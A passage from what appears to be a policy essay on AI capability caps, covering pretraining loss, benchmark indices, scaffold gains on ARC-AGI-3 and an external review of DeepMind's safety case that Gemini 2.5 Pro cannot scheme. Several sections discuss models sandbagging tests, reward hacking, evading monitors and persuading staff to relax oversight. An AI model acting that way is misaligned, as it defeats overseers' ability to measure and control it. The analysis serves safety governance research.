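| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

OpenAI trained o1 and o3, unlike GPT-4o, to reason at length before answering. They score 15.5 and 22 points higher than GPT-4o at almost the same loss. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four OpenAI models but scores 12 points below o3, and a limit of 0.89 would have banned GPT-4.5 while allowing o3.

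The second drawback is that a company can change its loss without changing much else. oaoage mentions that loss depends on how a company organises its training and on the format of the test. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, gives the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite because it gives zero probability to some tokens that do occur, but it could have any level of capability. A company that wanted to stay within the limit could look for a more practical way to raise its loss without reducing capability. Davidmanheim thinks loss is harder to game than most plausible alternatives, but agrees that deliberate sabotage would be easy.

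Even honest companies would have trouble comparing their pretraining losses. Suppose two models predict a paragraph equally well, with a total loss of 120, but one splits it into 120 tokens and the other into 160. Their losses per token are 1.0 and 0.75. Davidmanheim says Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so they would look closer to a limit than they are. Dividing by the number of characters would solve this problem. But each company also tests on its own code, so Kaplan thinks outsiders can compare only how steeply the loss curves fall. If the companies agreed on a shared test, they would have to keep it out of everyone's training data for as long as the limit lasted.

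Third, a limit on pre-training could lead companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) quotes Kaplan's warning that this "may be a more dangerous path". One reason to take this warning seriously is that reinforcement learning rewards whatever gets a high score, which can include cheating that the grader fails to notice. The limit is meant to give people time to understand their models, but it could leave them with models that are harder to trust.

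Before this reply, Mowshowitz had complained that Anthropic preferred capability tests to loss without naming a concrete alternative. Kaplan now suggests using several measures: overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. He also wants independent testers, as well as evaluators who work inside the companies with roughly the access of Anthropic's own risk staff, and thinks scrutiny from regulators might discourage companies from gaming the figures. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes related measures, including how much AI research AI systems do on their own, how well people oversee the company's AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power.

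Kaplan's list better describes what people are worried about, but it is harder to turn into a rule. It has no formula for deciding whether a model may go ahead if it is more capable than the last one but also easier to monitor, so evaluators would have to make most of those decisions.

### Three years of progress at almost the same loss

OpenAI's curve is the clearest evidence against a permanent limit on loss alone. Mowshowitz sees little difference on it between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, and concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. If companies had agreed in 2023 to stop at about GPT-4's loss, they could still have made most of that progress. They might have made more, since they wouldn't have spent money on larger pre-training runs.

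The limit would have stopped some progress. Pre-training started to improve again with GPT-5.3, and Mowshowitz describes the change from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 as a huge leap. The model behind the breakthroughs in mathematics has a much lower loss than GPT-4. With the limit, AI would probably be less capable today, but it would not have stayed at GPT-4's level for three years.

The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the flat stretch in the curve could partly be an artefact. OpenAI admits that it measured loss on a small amount of text. It also changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and may not have corrected for that. Mowshowitz doubts that the flat stretch is an illusion, and Anthropic's three Claude models show the same pattern with another company's code. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on a public capability index began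 to rise 90 percent faster in April 2024, around the time that companies turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. This acceleration came during a period when, by OpenAI's figures, loss hardly moved.

Ivanov has measured the effect across companies, using 19 reasoning models with published weights that came out between January 2025 and July 2026. The method is a linear regression, which fits an equation of this form:

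index score = *a* + *b* × loss + *c* × release date

Among models with the same loss, scores rose by *c* = 6.9 points a year, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4.8 to 9.0. The best open-weight models, whose loss was not held fixed, gained 13.3 points a year. Progress at a fixed loss was therefore 52 percent as fast as overall progress, with an interval of 35 to 75 percent. After adjusting for differences in tokens, Ivanov got similar results whether the test text was code, web pages or a mixture.

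If the result carries over to other models, a limit on loss can at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov thinks that slowdown may be worth having, and it may be for people who want a few more years to prepare, but it is a poor result for a permanent cap. At 52 percent of the normal rate, ten years under the limit would bring about as much progress as five years without one. Nineteen models over 18 months are weak evidence for a ten-year forecast, and Ivanov isn't confident that the figure applies to the leading companies' unpublished models, especially once post-training is the main way left to improve. That last doubt suggests the limit might slow progress less than estimated.

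Suppose the hospital model's developer returns to it after three years and uses a new reinforcement learning method to train it to break into networks. The weights change, so a certificate for the frozen model would no longer apply. But the loss of the underlying pretrained model stays the same, so a certificate for everything at that loss would cover the new version even if nobody had tested it. A better scaffold would change neither the weights nor the loss, so both certificates would still apply.

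### Defining a level by benchmarks instead

A regulator could define the permitted level with an index like Anthropic's, which does register post-training. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, explain how to build one. They assume that each model has a single capability *C*, and that each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a slope *k*, which determines how quickly scores rise as models improve. An S-shaped curve links these numbers to the score that a model should get. In its simplest form:

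expected score = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*k*(*C* − *D*)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty gets half the questions right. With a slope of 1, a model 2 units better gets 88 percent and a model 4 units better gets 98 percent. Above that level, models' scores on the benchmark barely differ. A computer then finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the known scores. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared, as long as other models' scores link their tests. Ho and colleagues combined about 40 benchmarks and 200 models this way, without running any new tests.

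They also used the index to estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year, twice the rate that Scher and colleagues assume. If this rate applied to models below the MIRI treaty's limit, the treaty's buffer would last about seven months instead of a year.

An index also has weaknesses as a legal limit. A developer can monitor the loss during pre-training and stop before it reaches the limit, but can get an index score only by testing a model that already exists. Someone has to keep adding harder benchmarks as models improve. According to the reference notes *Epoch AI*, Anthropic's version uses about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, and its scores aren't directly comparable with those of the published version. Outsiders can't recalculate either Kaplan's 127 for GPT-4o or OpenAI's 0.904.

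A cap would also give companies a reason to push their index scores down. Ho and colleagues warn that developers can inflate a score by optimising a model for particular benchmarks without making it better in general. A company trying to stay below a limit could instead test its model with poor prompts and few tools, or leave out training that helps with the benchmarks but not with the work its customers pay for. The model might also underperform on purpose, and Pachocki expects models to get better at noticing tests. Loss is more robust in this respect, because measuring it takes no clever prompting and doesn't depend on whether the model tries.

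Both measures are averages, so a rival to the hospital model might receive extra security training and still stay well under the limit on either one. A cap on the average would need to be supplemented by separate tests for the abilities people fear most.

Ho and colleagues also point out that capability estimates vary with how people evaluate the model. A frozen model's loss on a given text never changes, but its index score can rise when someone tests it with better tools. This makes the index more informative, as long as people keep testing. But a model approved at 130 could later score 140 with the same weights, so the regulator would have to specify in the rule which test setup counts and whether the model must be withdrawn.

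## GPT-6.2 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3

In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent on the standard setup of ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning, and 100 percent on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). Both scores came from the same weights. No model had reached 100 percent before.

ARC-AGI-3 consists of turn-based puzzle games that come without instructions. A player has to work out the rules and the goal by experimenting, then plan a way to win. When the games came out in March 2026, every leading model scored below 1 percent, according to the news site The Decoder. People can solve all the games, and the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, had about 500 members of the public play first. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the players who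 finished it. A model's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people, so a model that wins by trying every possible move scores badly.

### What changed between the two runs

OpenAI had worked out most of the explanation in July, when its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8 percent. The low score was puzzling because the model had solved long-open problems in mathematics. OpenAI's staff found in the logs that the official software deleted the model's private reasoning after every move (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to figure out the game again each turn. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the software also dropped the oldest part.

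OpenAI turned on two settings it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's reasoning from turn to turn, and the other, compaction, summarises a long history instead of cutting it off. With both on, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and it wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48 percent.

ARC Prize replied that official scores leave out company-specific settings to keep comparisons fair, The Decoder reported. It now runs both kinds of test. In the Standard harness, every model gets the same minimal interface and decides which notes to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's reasoning and compacts long conversations. ARC Prize published the cost of each run for GPT-6 Astra, the version before GPT-6.2:

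| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Standard cost | Adapter score | Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

The adapted setup was cheaper at every level of effort. On games the model solved under both setups, it used 49 percent fewer tokens with the adapter. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the model scored 34 points higher with the adapter and reasoning switched off than without the adapter at maximum effort. According to TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026), OpenAI charges about 20 percent less for GPT-6.2 Astra.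 With the same number of tokens, its runs would cost about $21,000 on the standard setup and $15,000 on the adapted one.

ARC Prize reports both results on its leaderboard and labels each with its setup. It considers the standard score the fair way to compare companies, and the adapter score a measure of what a model can do with the tools its developer built for it. OpenAI led with the higher figure, and its *GPT-6 Astra* says that the model "saturates" the test.

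A regulator using ARC-AGI-3 to set a cap would have to choose between the two scores. Under a limit of 75 percent on the standard setup, GPT-6.2 Astra would be legal, but Claude Fable 5.2, which scores 81.2 percent, would not. Google's Gemini 4 Argon would also be legal at 49.8 percent, although Faisal reports that it scores 97.5 percent with an adapter. The standard score is useful for ranking models, but a safety rule should use the higher score because users can get that performance as soon as the model is on sale.

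### How a scaffold gets more out of the same weights

A better scaffold could help the hospital model, which failed all 100 of its runs, in several ways.

The scaffold could provide more tools. A language model only writes text, so the scaffold detects text in an agreed format, runs it as a command and adds the result to what the model reads next. This lets the model use tools for work it does badly without them. When ARC Prize gave GPT-6 Astra the ability to run code, the model wrote a program to find its way through a maze game. It then added programs for the combat rules and the moving patrols, and another to compare its predictions with what happened on the screen. ARC Prize gave a mid-year award to a much smaller model that plays by writing and running Python.

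Memory helps because a model can read only so much text at a time. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system in which each agent keeps files of the rules it has confirmed, the guesses it has ruled out and the scripts it may need again. With files like these, the hospital model's second run would begin with a list of everything the first run had tried. The 100 runs would become one long attack, and its chance of success could be far higher than an estimate based on separate runs.

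A scaffold can also make many attempts and keep the best. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the attempts are independent, and a perfect checker recognises success, then the chance that at least one of *k* attempts works is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% | 99.996% |
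| 10% | 65.1% | 99.997% | Almost 100% |

Someone breaking into a network has a nearly perfect way to check each attempt, because they either get in or don't. Many other tasks have no checker this reliable. Suppose *p* is 1 percent and the checker accepts every correct answer but also 5 percent of wrong ones. The first answer it accepts is then correct with probability 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05), or about 17 percent, and more attempts don't raise that probability.

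The assumption that repeated attempts are independent often fails too. Repetition helps a lot if a model that averages 1 percent on a set of tasks has a 1 percent chance of solving each one. But the model might instead always solve one task in a hundred and never solve the others, and then repetition doesn't help at all. Testers can tell these cases apart only by running each task many times.

Longer reasoning puts more computation into the same problem, because each step the model writes becomes part of the input for the next. It also gives the model a chance to notice mistakes. A team of copies spreads this computation over several chains of reasoning. For ARC-AGI-2, an older test with fixed puzzles instead of games, Frieder has independent agents write and test programs in separate workspaces. Another agent then inspects their solutions and revises the answers.

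Frieder's system scored 75.56 on ARC-AGI-3 in nine hours on a single graphics card without internet access. It ran a compressed version of the open-weight model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. The games came from a separate competition, so the score doesn't establish that the system beats GPT-6.2 Astra on the standard setup. Frieder also retrained the model in several ways and attributes the result to a combination of many choices, so it is unclear how much the scaffold contributed.

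An older case shows how much scaffolds alone may raise a score. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reported GPT-4's results on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs that a model has to fix. GPT-4 fixed 2.7 percent of them with an early scaffold that only looked up relevant files, and 28.3 percent with CodeR, which divides the job among several agents. OpenAI released several versions of GPT-4 in that period, so some of the tenfold rise may come from changes to the weights.

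### Twenty times the training compute

Davidson and colleagues introduced compute-equivalent gain, which values an enhancement by the extra training compute it would replace. Here is one example from each of their five types:

| Type | Example | Gain | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Fine-tuning a model to use a calculator, a search engine and a calendar | Above 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | Unchanged |
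| Prompting | Showing the model a few solved examples | Above 26 on one language benchmark, lower on others | 5 to 50 times |
| Scaffolding | An agent that gives subtasks to copies of itself and learns from mistakes | Above 10 on a coding benchmark | About 80 times |
| Choosing among solutions | Six ways to pick from thousands of candidate programs | About 6 on a coding benchmark | Less than 2 times |
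| Better data | Fine-tuning a small model on a larger model's explanations | About 10 on a range of benchmarks | Unchanged |

Most of the surveyed enhancements had gains above 5, and some had gains above 20. The first row shows how these gains were estimated without running experiments. Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion weights and a set of tools, did better on these benchmarks than GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights and took about 20 times as much computation to train, so the gain from the tools must be more than 20. The fine-tuning needed only about 0.1 percent of the original training computation, though it changed the weights.

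Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation used to train leading models was growing by a factor of four to five each year. At a factor of 4.5, a 20-fold increase takes log 20 / log 4.5, or about two years. If better algorithms also cut the necessary computation by a factor of three every year, the same progress takes about 14 months. On some tasks, a single enhancement could therefore undo one or two years of the effect of a cap that stopped larger training runs.

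Step-by-step prompting (a gain of at least 9) and a verifier (at least 26) may not together be worth 234 times the compute, because they may correct the same mistakes. If a model fails 40 tasks out of 100, and each of two enhancements fixes 20 of these, using both could fix anywhere from 20 to 40. In one example from the survey, cleaner training data had a gain of about 5 on science benchmarks, and adding a majority vote among several answers raised it only to above 6. On mathematics benchmarks, the same addition raised the gain from above 67 to above 2,000. Most of these figures are lower bounds, so the comparison is rough, but it shows that a regulator can't calculate the combined gain from the separate ones. Davidson and colleagues leave open how much improvement all the enhancements could provide together.

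### Whether the gains level off

A defender of indefinite certificates could reply that any model has a limited amount of ability to draw out, and that people might find most of it in the first year and little more after that.

According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, scores typically flatten as models think for longer. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that in December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7 percent on the first ARC-AGI test with 6 samples per task, and 87.5 percent with 1,024 samples and 172 times the computation. The extra computation roughly halved the number of failures, and another 172-fold increase would presumably achieve less.

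GPT-6 Astra's gains on the standard setup also shrink as effort increases. Its score rose by 4.5 points from high effort to extra high, and by 3.4 points from extra high to maximum, about three-quarters as much. If each further step added three-quarters as much as the one before, the score would never pass about 73 percent. A tester who had only these runs could have reported 73 percent as the model's ceiling, with what looked like good evidence. But the same model scored 99.9 percent when it could keep its reasoning from one move to the next.

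So a plateau in one setup may reflect a limit of that setup rather than of the model. The adapted runs also look flat, at 97 to 100 percent, but that is because they are at or near the test's maximum score. They don't show how much harder a game the model could solve.

The defender still has a decent argument. OpenAI trains its models to work with retained reasoning, and the standard setup took that away from GPT-6.2 Astra. Restoring it can produce a gain only once, and a tester can get that gain in advance by using the developer's own product. METR's *Measuring Time Horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) partly supports this argument. It compared METR's simple scaffolds with Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding products and found that the products didn't clearly increase the length of the tasks that models could complete. Large jumps from a new scaffold may be fairly rare once the basics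 are right.

They still happen outside the company that made the model. Strands Agents, which makes an open-source toolkit for building AI agents, reports a score of 99.95 percent on ARC-AGI-3 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, whose existing score was 30.16 percent. Strands Agents was advertising its own software and ran the test itself, so this is weaker evidence than ARC Prize's two runs. Another outside scaffold made a smaller difference. According to ARC Prize, the best commercial model at the end of 2025 scored 37.6 percent on ARC-AGI-2 for $2.20 a task, while the best scaffold, built around Gemini 3 Pro, scored 54 percent for $30 a task.

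The most relevant measurements for dangerous abilities come from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. For *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026), the institute had models attack simulated networks, including a corporate one that takes 32 steps to break into completely. Raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved results by up to 59 percent and required no particular skill from the person running the model. Progress rose roughly with the logarithm of the budget, and the institute saw no plateau.

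On a logarithmic curve, each tenfold increase in the budget adds about the same number of steps. The next such gain would take a billion tokens, which is expensive, so the limit is what an attacker can afford. That limit rises as computing gets cheaper. If prices halved every year, the same money would buy ten times as many tokens after a little more than three years, and an attacker would get the extra steps from the frozen model without spending more.

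### The attack on HAWK

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) reports an ability that few testers would have had the budget to find. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures that quantum computers couldn't forge, and it had survived two years of expert review. Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found an attack that effectively halves the strength of its keys. Cryptographers measure strength in bits, so halving a strength of 128 bits cuts an attack from 2^128 steps to 2^64. HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the next day. Nobody had deployed it, so the attack did no damage.

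Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, nearly four months before it published the attack. If nobody changed the weights in between, the model could already carry out the attack when its first testers examined it. To discover this, they would have needed to choose this problem and spend enough on it, since the attack took 60 hours of work and about $100,000 in usage. At a steady rate of spending, a tester with $20,000, roughly the price of one ARC-AGI-3 run, would have run out of money after 12 hours.

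We can't infer from the four months how long users keep finding new abilities. Perhaps somebody could have found the attack in the first week, and Mythos Preview may be able to do other things that nobody will try for years. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, and people were still finding much better ways to have it fix software more than a year later. How soon people discover an ability depends on how many of them are looking and what they are looking for. A year without new discoveries after release is good evidence only if skilled people spent that year looking for them.

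A regulator who relied on customers' impressions could badly underestimate what a more skilled user can do with the same weights. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) describes mostly negative reactions to GPT-6.2 Astra, and TecStudio mentions complaints about odd questions and repeated steps. Yet Mowshowitz considers the model extremely intelligent and very useful to people who know how to get at that intelligence.

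### How large a safety margin should be

A regulator can allow for better elicitation by approving a model only if it falls well short of the dangerous level. Let *S* be the best score that testers can get today on some dangerous task, *H* the score at which the model becomes dangerous, and *M*(*T*) the most that the score is likely to rise over the next *T* years at fixed weights. The model qualifies if

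*S* + *M*(*T*) < *H*

Suppose the hospital break-in takes 32 steps, the model completes 12, and the regulator considers 24 dangerous. The certificate then depends on evidence that new scaffolds and larger budgets will add fewer than 12 steps during its term. Davidson and colleagues' safety buffer is the same idea, but nobody has the data to say how large it should be.

The most useful data would come from testing old models again. Every year, testers would rerun models that had been frozen for one, two or three years on the same tasks, using the newest scaffolds. The difference between each model's new score and its first one would directly measure *M*. Developers would have to keep the old weights available and record exactly how they ran the original tests, which ARC Prize's labels and cost figures make possible for its own games. The tasks would also have to be hard enough that no model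 gets a perfect score, because testers couldn't measure how far such a model's ability exceeds the test.

Results at several budgets would help separate the effect of money from the effect of ideas. Testers could run each model with 1 million, 10 million and 100 million tokens and use the slope of the scores to estimate what cheaper computing will add. The GPT-6 Astra results show that this slope can't predict what a new scaffold will add. To estimate that, a regulator could hire a second team, give it more time than the first, and measure how much higher it scores. A public prize would attract more people. Faisal reports that 8,466 teams submitted 98,208 entries to ARC Prize's two 2026 competitions, and that the winning score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 24.03 to 91.25 percent in a year. Those teams could change models as well as scaffolds, so a competition meant to measure *M* would have to require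 everyone to use the same frozen weights.

The margin should cover an unusually large rise as well as the average one, and that takes data from many models. Suppose a regulator wants a margin large enough for 95 percent of models and sets it to the largest rise among *n* old ones. The chance that this margin is large enough is 1 − 0.95^*n*, which reaches 95 percent only at *n* = 59. This assumes that the old models are a random sample of the kind the regulator will have to judge, and they aren't. Davidson and colleagues note that many enhancements work only on sufficiently large models, so the rises seen in older, weaker models could be too small.

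Even perfect records would cover only a few years, because large numbers of people have tried to get the most out of language models only since about 2022. So nobody can have measured *M*(10) or *M*(30). A regulator could use such data to support a two-year certificate, then test the model again before renewing it. Buhl, Sett and colleagues give two years as an example term for a safety case.

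## Google DeepMind's case that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not scheme

Google DeepMind published a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro that uses test results to build an argument readers can check step by step. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) argue that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals its developers didn't intend. They argue that it would need two abilities to do so and lacks at least one. The first is stealth, the ability to act without its human overseers noticing. The second is situational awareness, the ability to know facts about itself and its surroundings, seek out more of them, and use them.

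*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) found important gaps in the argument. Most would matter even more if DeepMind had claimed that the model was safe indefinitely.

### The argument in eight steps

Slightly simplified, the argument runs as follows:

1. Ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled people from doing severe harm from inside a company.
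2. The company oversees the AI at least as well as it oversees its employees.
3. So, from 1 and 2, a misaligned AI would need the stealth of a top human expert to do severe harm.
4. It would also need at least basic situational awareness.
5. Gemini 2.5 Pro does worse than people on tests of stealth, and these tests reflect the stealth that real scheming would take.
6. The model fails tests of situational awareness, and a model that fails them lacks even basic awareness.
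7. So, from 5 or 6, the model lacks stealth, awareness or both.
8. So, from 3, 4 and 7, it could not do severe harm by scheming.

Let *H* stand for severe harm through scheming, *S* for stealth and *A* for awareness. Steps 3 and 4 amount to *H* → (*S* ∧ *A*), meaning harm requires both abilities. Step 7 is ¬*S* ∨ ¬*A*, meaning the model lacks at least one. Together these imply ¬*H*, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise.

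Step 7 needs only one of the two sets of tests to be right, but how much this strengthens the case depends on whether both sets could be wrong for the same reason. If a reader thinks each set is 80 percent likely to be right and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.2 × 0.2, or 96 percent. However, a model that sandbagged could fail both sets on purpose. If all of the reader's doubt is about sandbagging, the second set adds nothing and the chance stays at 80 percent.

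Step 5 rests on five tests and step 6 on eleven. All of them use harmless tasks as proxies for the dangerous behaviour. Phuong and colleagues compared the stealth results with those of human testers, but warned readers to take these human baselines "with a pinch of salt" because there were few of them and the results were noisy. They also called their pass thresholds "somewhat arbitrary".

The stealth results were mixed. Barrett and colleagues judge that two of the five tests meaningfully support the claim that the model lacks top-level stealth. They consider a third test weaker support, because a model could fail it just by planning badly, and the other two weak evidence against the claim. In one of those two, AI models swayed people's decisions 35 to 56 percent of the time without anyone noticing. The awareness results were more consistent. Current models did not reliably show the behaviour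 that the eleven tests measure.

### How the review worked

Six people each spent about one day a week for three months reviewing the case, or roughly four months of full-time work in total. They had backgrounds in safety engineering, machine learning and AI governance, though some had never worked on a safety case. Each read the case alone and wrote down doubts before hearing anyone else's. They then divided up the work of checking the logic, the cited literature and how strongly the test results supported the case. They also drew their own model of the system and worked out how it could cause serious harm.

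They looked for defeaters, which are doubts that would undermine part of the argument if they proved correct. Under their method, Assurance 2.0, a safety case is complete only when no credible doubt remains that could change its conclusion. They tried to show that the system was unsafe, to counter the bias of people who have written a case for their own product.

Phuong and colleagues don't define severe harm, so the reviewers chose a threshold of more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. The case covers "internal deployment", but the reviewers couldn't tell whether that meant DeepMind or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and software on billions of devices. They also couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on a release or meant it as research.

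Barrett and colleagues also praised much of the case. It avoids the harder problem of proving that a model is aligned, and Phuong and colleagues set it out clearly, designed thoughtful tests, published them for others to use, and listed many of the defeaters themselves. The reviewers consider the case unusually explicit for a public AI safety document.

### The weak steps

DeepMind's diagram of its argument lists "threat modelling and examples" as support for step 1, but the reviewers found neither in the paper. The closest they found was a short paragraph asserting that oversight of employees has historically been good enough. They offer two counterexamples. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the United Kingdom alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty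 code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million.

Knight Capital's loss was below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold. Both cases were also accidents, so they don't directly show that an employee with ordinary stealth could do this much damage on purpose. But a single change that passed CrowdStrike's review did enormous harm, and an AI that wanted to do harm might need only one such change.

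Step 2 is weaker, and Phuong and colleagues concede much of the problem. An AI works faster than people and may produce more code than anyone can review. Companies also save money by checking less of it. A model that is superhuman at coding may do things its reviewers don't understand. Barrett and colleagues add that reviewers get tired, come to trust the AI and work under time pressure, and that AI may write the software that monitors AI.

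This is less of an inability argument than it appears. A true inability argument would hold even with no restrictions, but step 2 makes this one depend on close oversight. If that oversight gets worse, the model needs less stealth to do harm, even if its weights are frozen.

For step 4, Phuong and colleagues cite expert consensus. The reviewers read the cited works and found support for a weaker claim, that deliberate scheming requires some awareness. None establishes that the basic level is the minimum for severe harm, and one also discusses alignment failures that require no awareness. A model also might not need to work out where it is running, because it could learn this from its instructions, its notes from earlier sessions or a careless employee.

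The reviewers then asked how much more likely each test result would be if the claim were true than if it were false. They answered with verbal grades because they thought numerical estimates would be too subjective.

| Claim | Support from the evidence |
|---|---|
| The stealth tasks reflect the stealth that real scheming would take | Moderate |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro does worse than people on them | Moderate |
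| It lacks top human-level stealth | Weak |
| A model that fails the awareness tasks lacks basic awareness | Weak |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro fails them | Moderate |
| It lacks sufficient awareness | Weak |

The eleven awareness tests provide less evidence than eleven independent tests would, because nine of them check whether the model notices the same kind of obstacle. The reviewers count about three distinct tests. Suppose, as a made-up example, that a model without the ability fails any given test 95 percent of the time, while a model with it fails 60 percent of the time because it gives up early or uses its tools badly. Each independent failure then multiplies the odds that the model lacks the ability by 0.95/0.60, or about 1.6. Starting from even odds, eleven independent failures raise the probability that it lacks the ability to 99 percent, but three raise it only to 80 percent.

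DeepMind's tests also examine only the language model, which is one of eleven components in the reviewers' model of a realistic deployment. The others include the scaffold, memory, tools, monitors and human reviewers. The tests mostly run in a single session, so they would miss awareness that builds up as a model takes notes over several weeks.

The reviewers also see the two-branch structure as a weakness. A model with stealth but no awareness could still do harm if someone gave it the information it needed, and one with awareness but no stealth might persuade staff to relax their oversight. They recommend arguing that the model lacks both abilities, which is safer but harder to show. If each set of tests has an 80 percent chance of being right, and their errors are independent, the chance that both are right is only 64 percent.

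DeepMind had limited contact with the reviewers. Mary Phuong clarified the main claim before they started, and the company had a chance to comment on a draft. DeepMind's best defence is in the original paper, where it acknowledges that the tests may be too narrow, that the model may have sandbagged and that oversight may be weaker than assumed, but still expects the case to hold in the near future. This is a reasonable position for a research paper, but Barrett and colleagues judged it by the standard for a deployment decision. To meet that standard, DeepMind would have to estimate the remaining risk and explain why it is acceptable, as well as list ways the case could fail. Barrett and colleagues say the gaps reflect the state of the whole field.

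### What the reviewers recommend

Barrett and colleagues want developers to state which decision a safety case supports, which version of the system it covers, who will use it and with what permissions, and which parts of the argument are weakest. Developers should publish the full design of their tests, including prompts, tools, thresholds and any measures against sandbagging. Ideally, trusted reviewers could run the tests themselves and change the conditions. If details have to stay secret, the developer should still say that they exist and what part they play in the argument.

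They advise reviewers to work out the routes to harm and judge the severity of the risk before reading the developer's analysis, so that they don't just adopt its assumptions. The two sides should then discuss the case over several rounds. Closer contact with DeepMind might have led the reviewers to reject the case early and ask for the missing documents. They also want the case's author to be the organisation rather than named employees, because the organisation takes responsibility for the release and people find it awkward to criticise individuals.

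In one of their three counter-cases, they argue that test results on a product, even from a perfect set of tests, can't justify a high-risk deployment without evidence about the organisation behind it. That evidence has to show that the tested version is the one in use, that the model couldn't tamper with the testing software, and that safety staff are competent and have the authority to stop a deployment.

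### Lessons from reactors, aircraft and cars

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) make this point about organisations central to a wider critique. They compare AI safety cases with those in established industries, starting with British nuclear power, which formally adopted them in 1965. They direct much of their criticism at Clymer and colleagues and at Buhl and colleagues, who justify using safety cases for AI partly by the record of safety cases in such industries. Feakins and colleagues reply that this record is relevant only if AI developers adopt the methods behind it, and that so far they mostly haven't.

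Their main complaint is that AI developers tend to write the safety case after they have built the model, and argue that it is safe because tests found nothing wrong. Aircraft engines are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout development, and a test such as firing birds into an engine is one step among many. A nuclear or aviation safety case starts before the system is built, and people update it until the system goes out of service. An AI developer working this way would record which dangerous material it left out of the training data and why it chose its training method.

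Engineers in these industries also keep a hazard log, a running list of what could go wrong and what they are doing about it. They eliminate a hazard if they can and otherwise make it less likely or less severe. A nuclear plant can't eliminate the possibility of a radioactive spill, so a named risk owner has to decide whether to accept the remaining risk. In Britain the usual standard is "as low as reasonably practicable", under which the owner may stop reducing the risk when the cost of further improvements would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Carmakers follow an international standard with stricter requirements for more dangerous failures. Feakins and colleagues warn that without this kind of work, a safety case can become "paper safety", a document used to rubber-stamp a decision.

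They admit that some methods won't transfer to AI. Engineers can sometimes prove mathematically that a simple program meets its specification, but nobody can do that for a large neural network with general abilities. But a power plant can run for decades because its operator has to keep the safety case true for as long as the plant runs, not because somebody once proved it would always be safe. An AI certificate could work the same way, with no fixed end date but a continuing duty to maintain the case.

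Feakins and colleagues also object to Clymer and colleagues' proposal to turn successful safety arguments into fixed standards. They think a safety case must fit a specific system and context, and change as they do. A certificate for every system below a capability cap would be such a fixed standard, and it would cover systems that have no safety case of their own.

### What it would take to remove the end date

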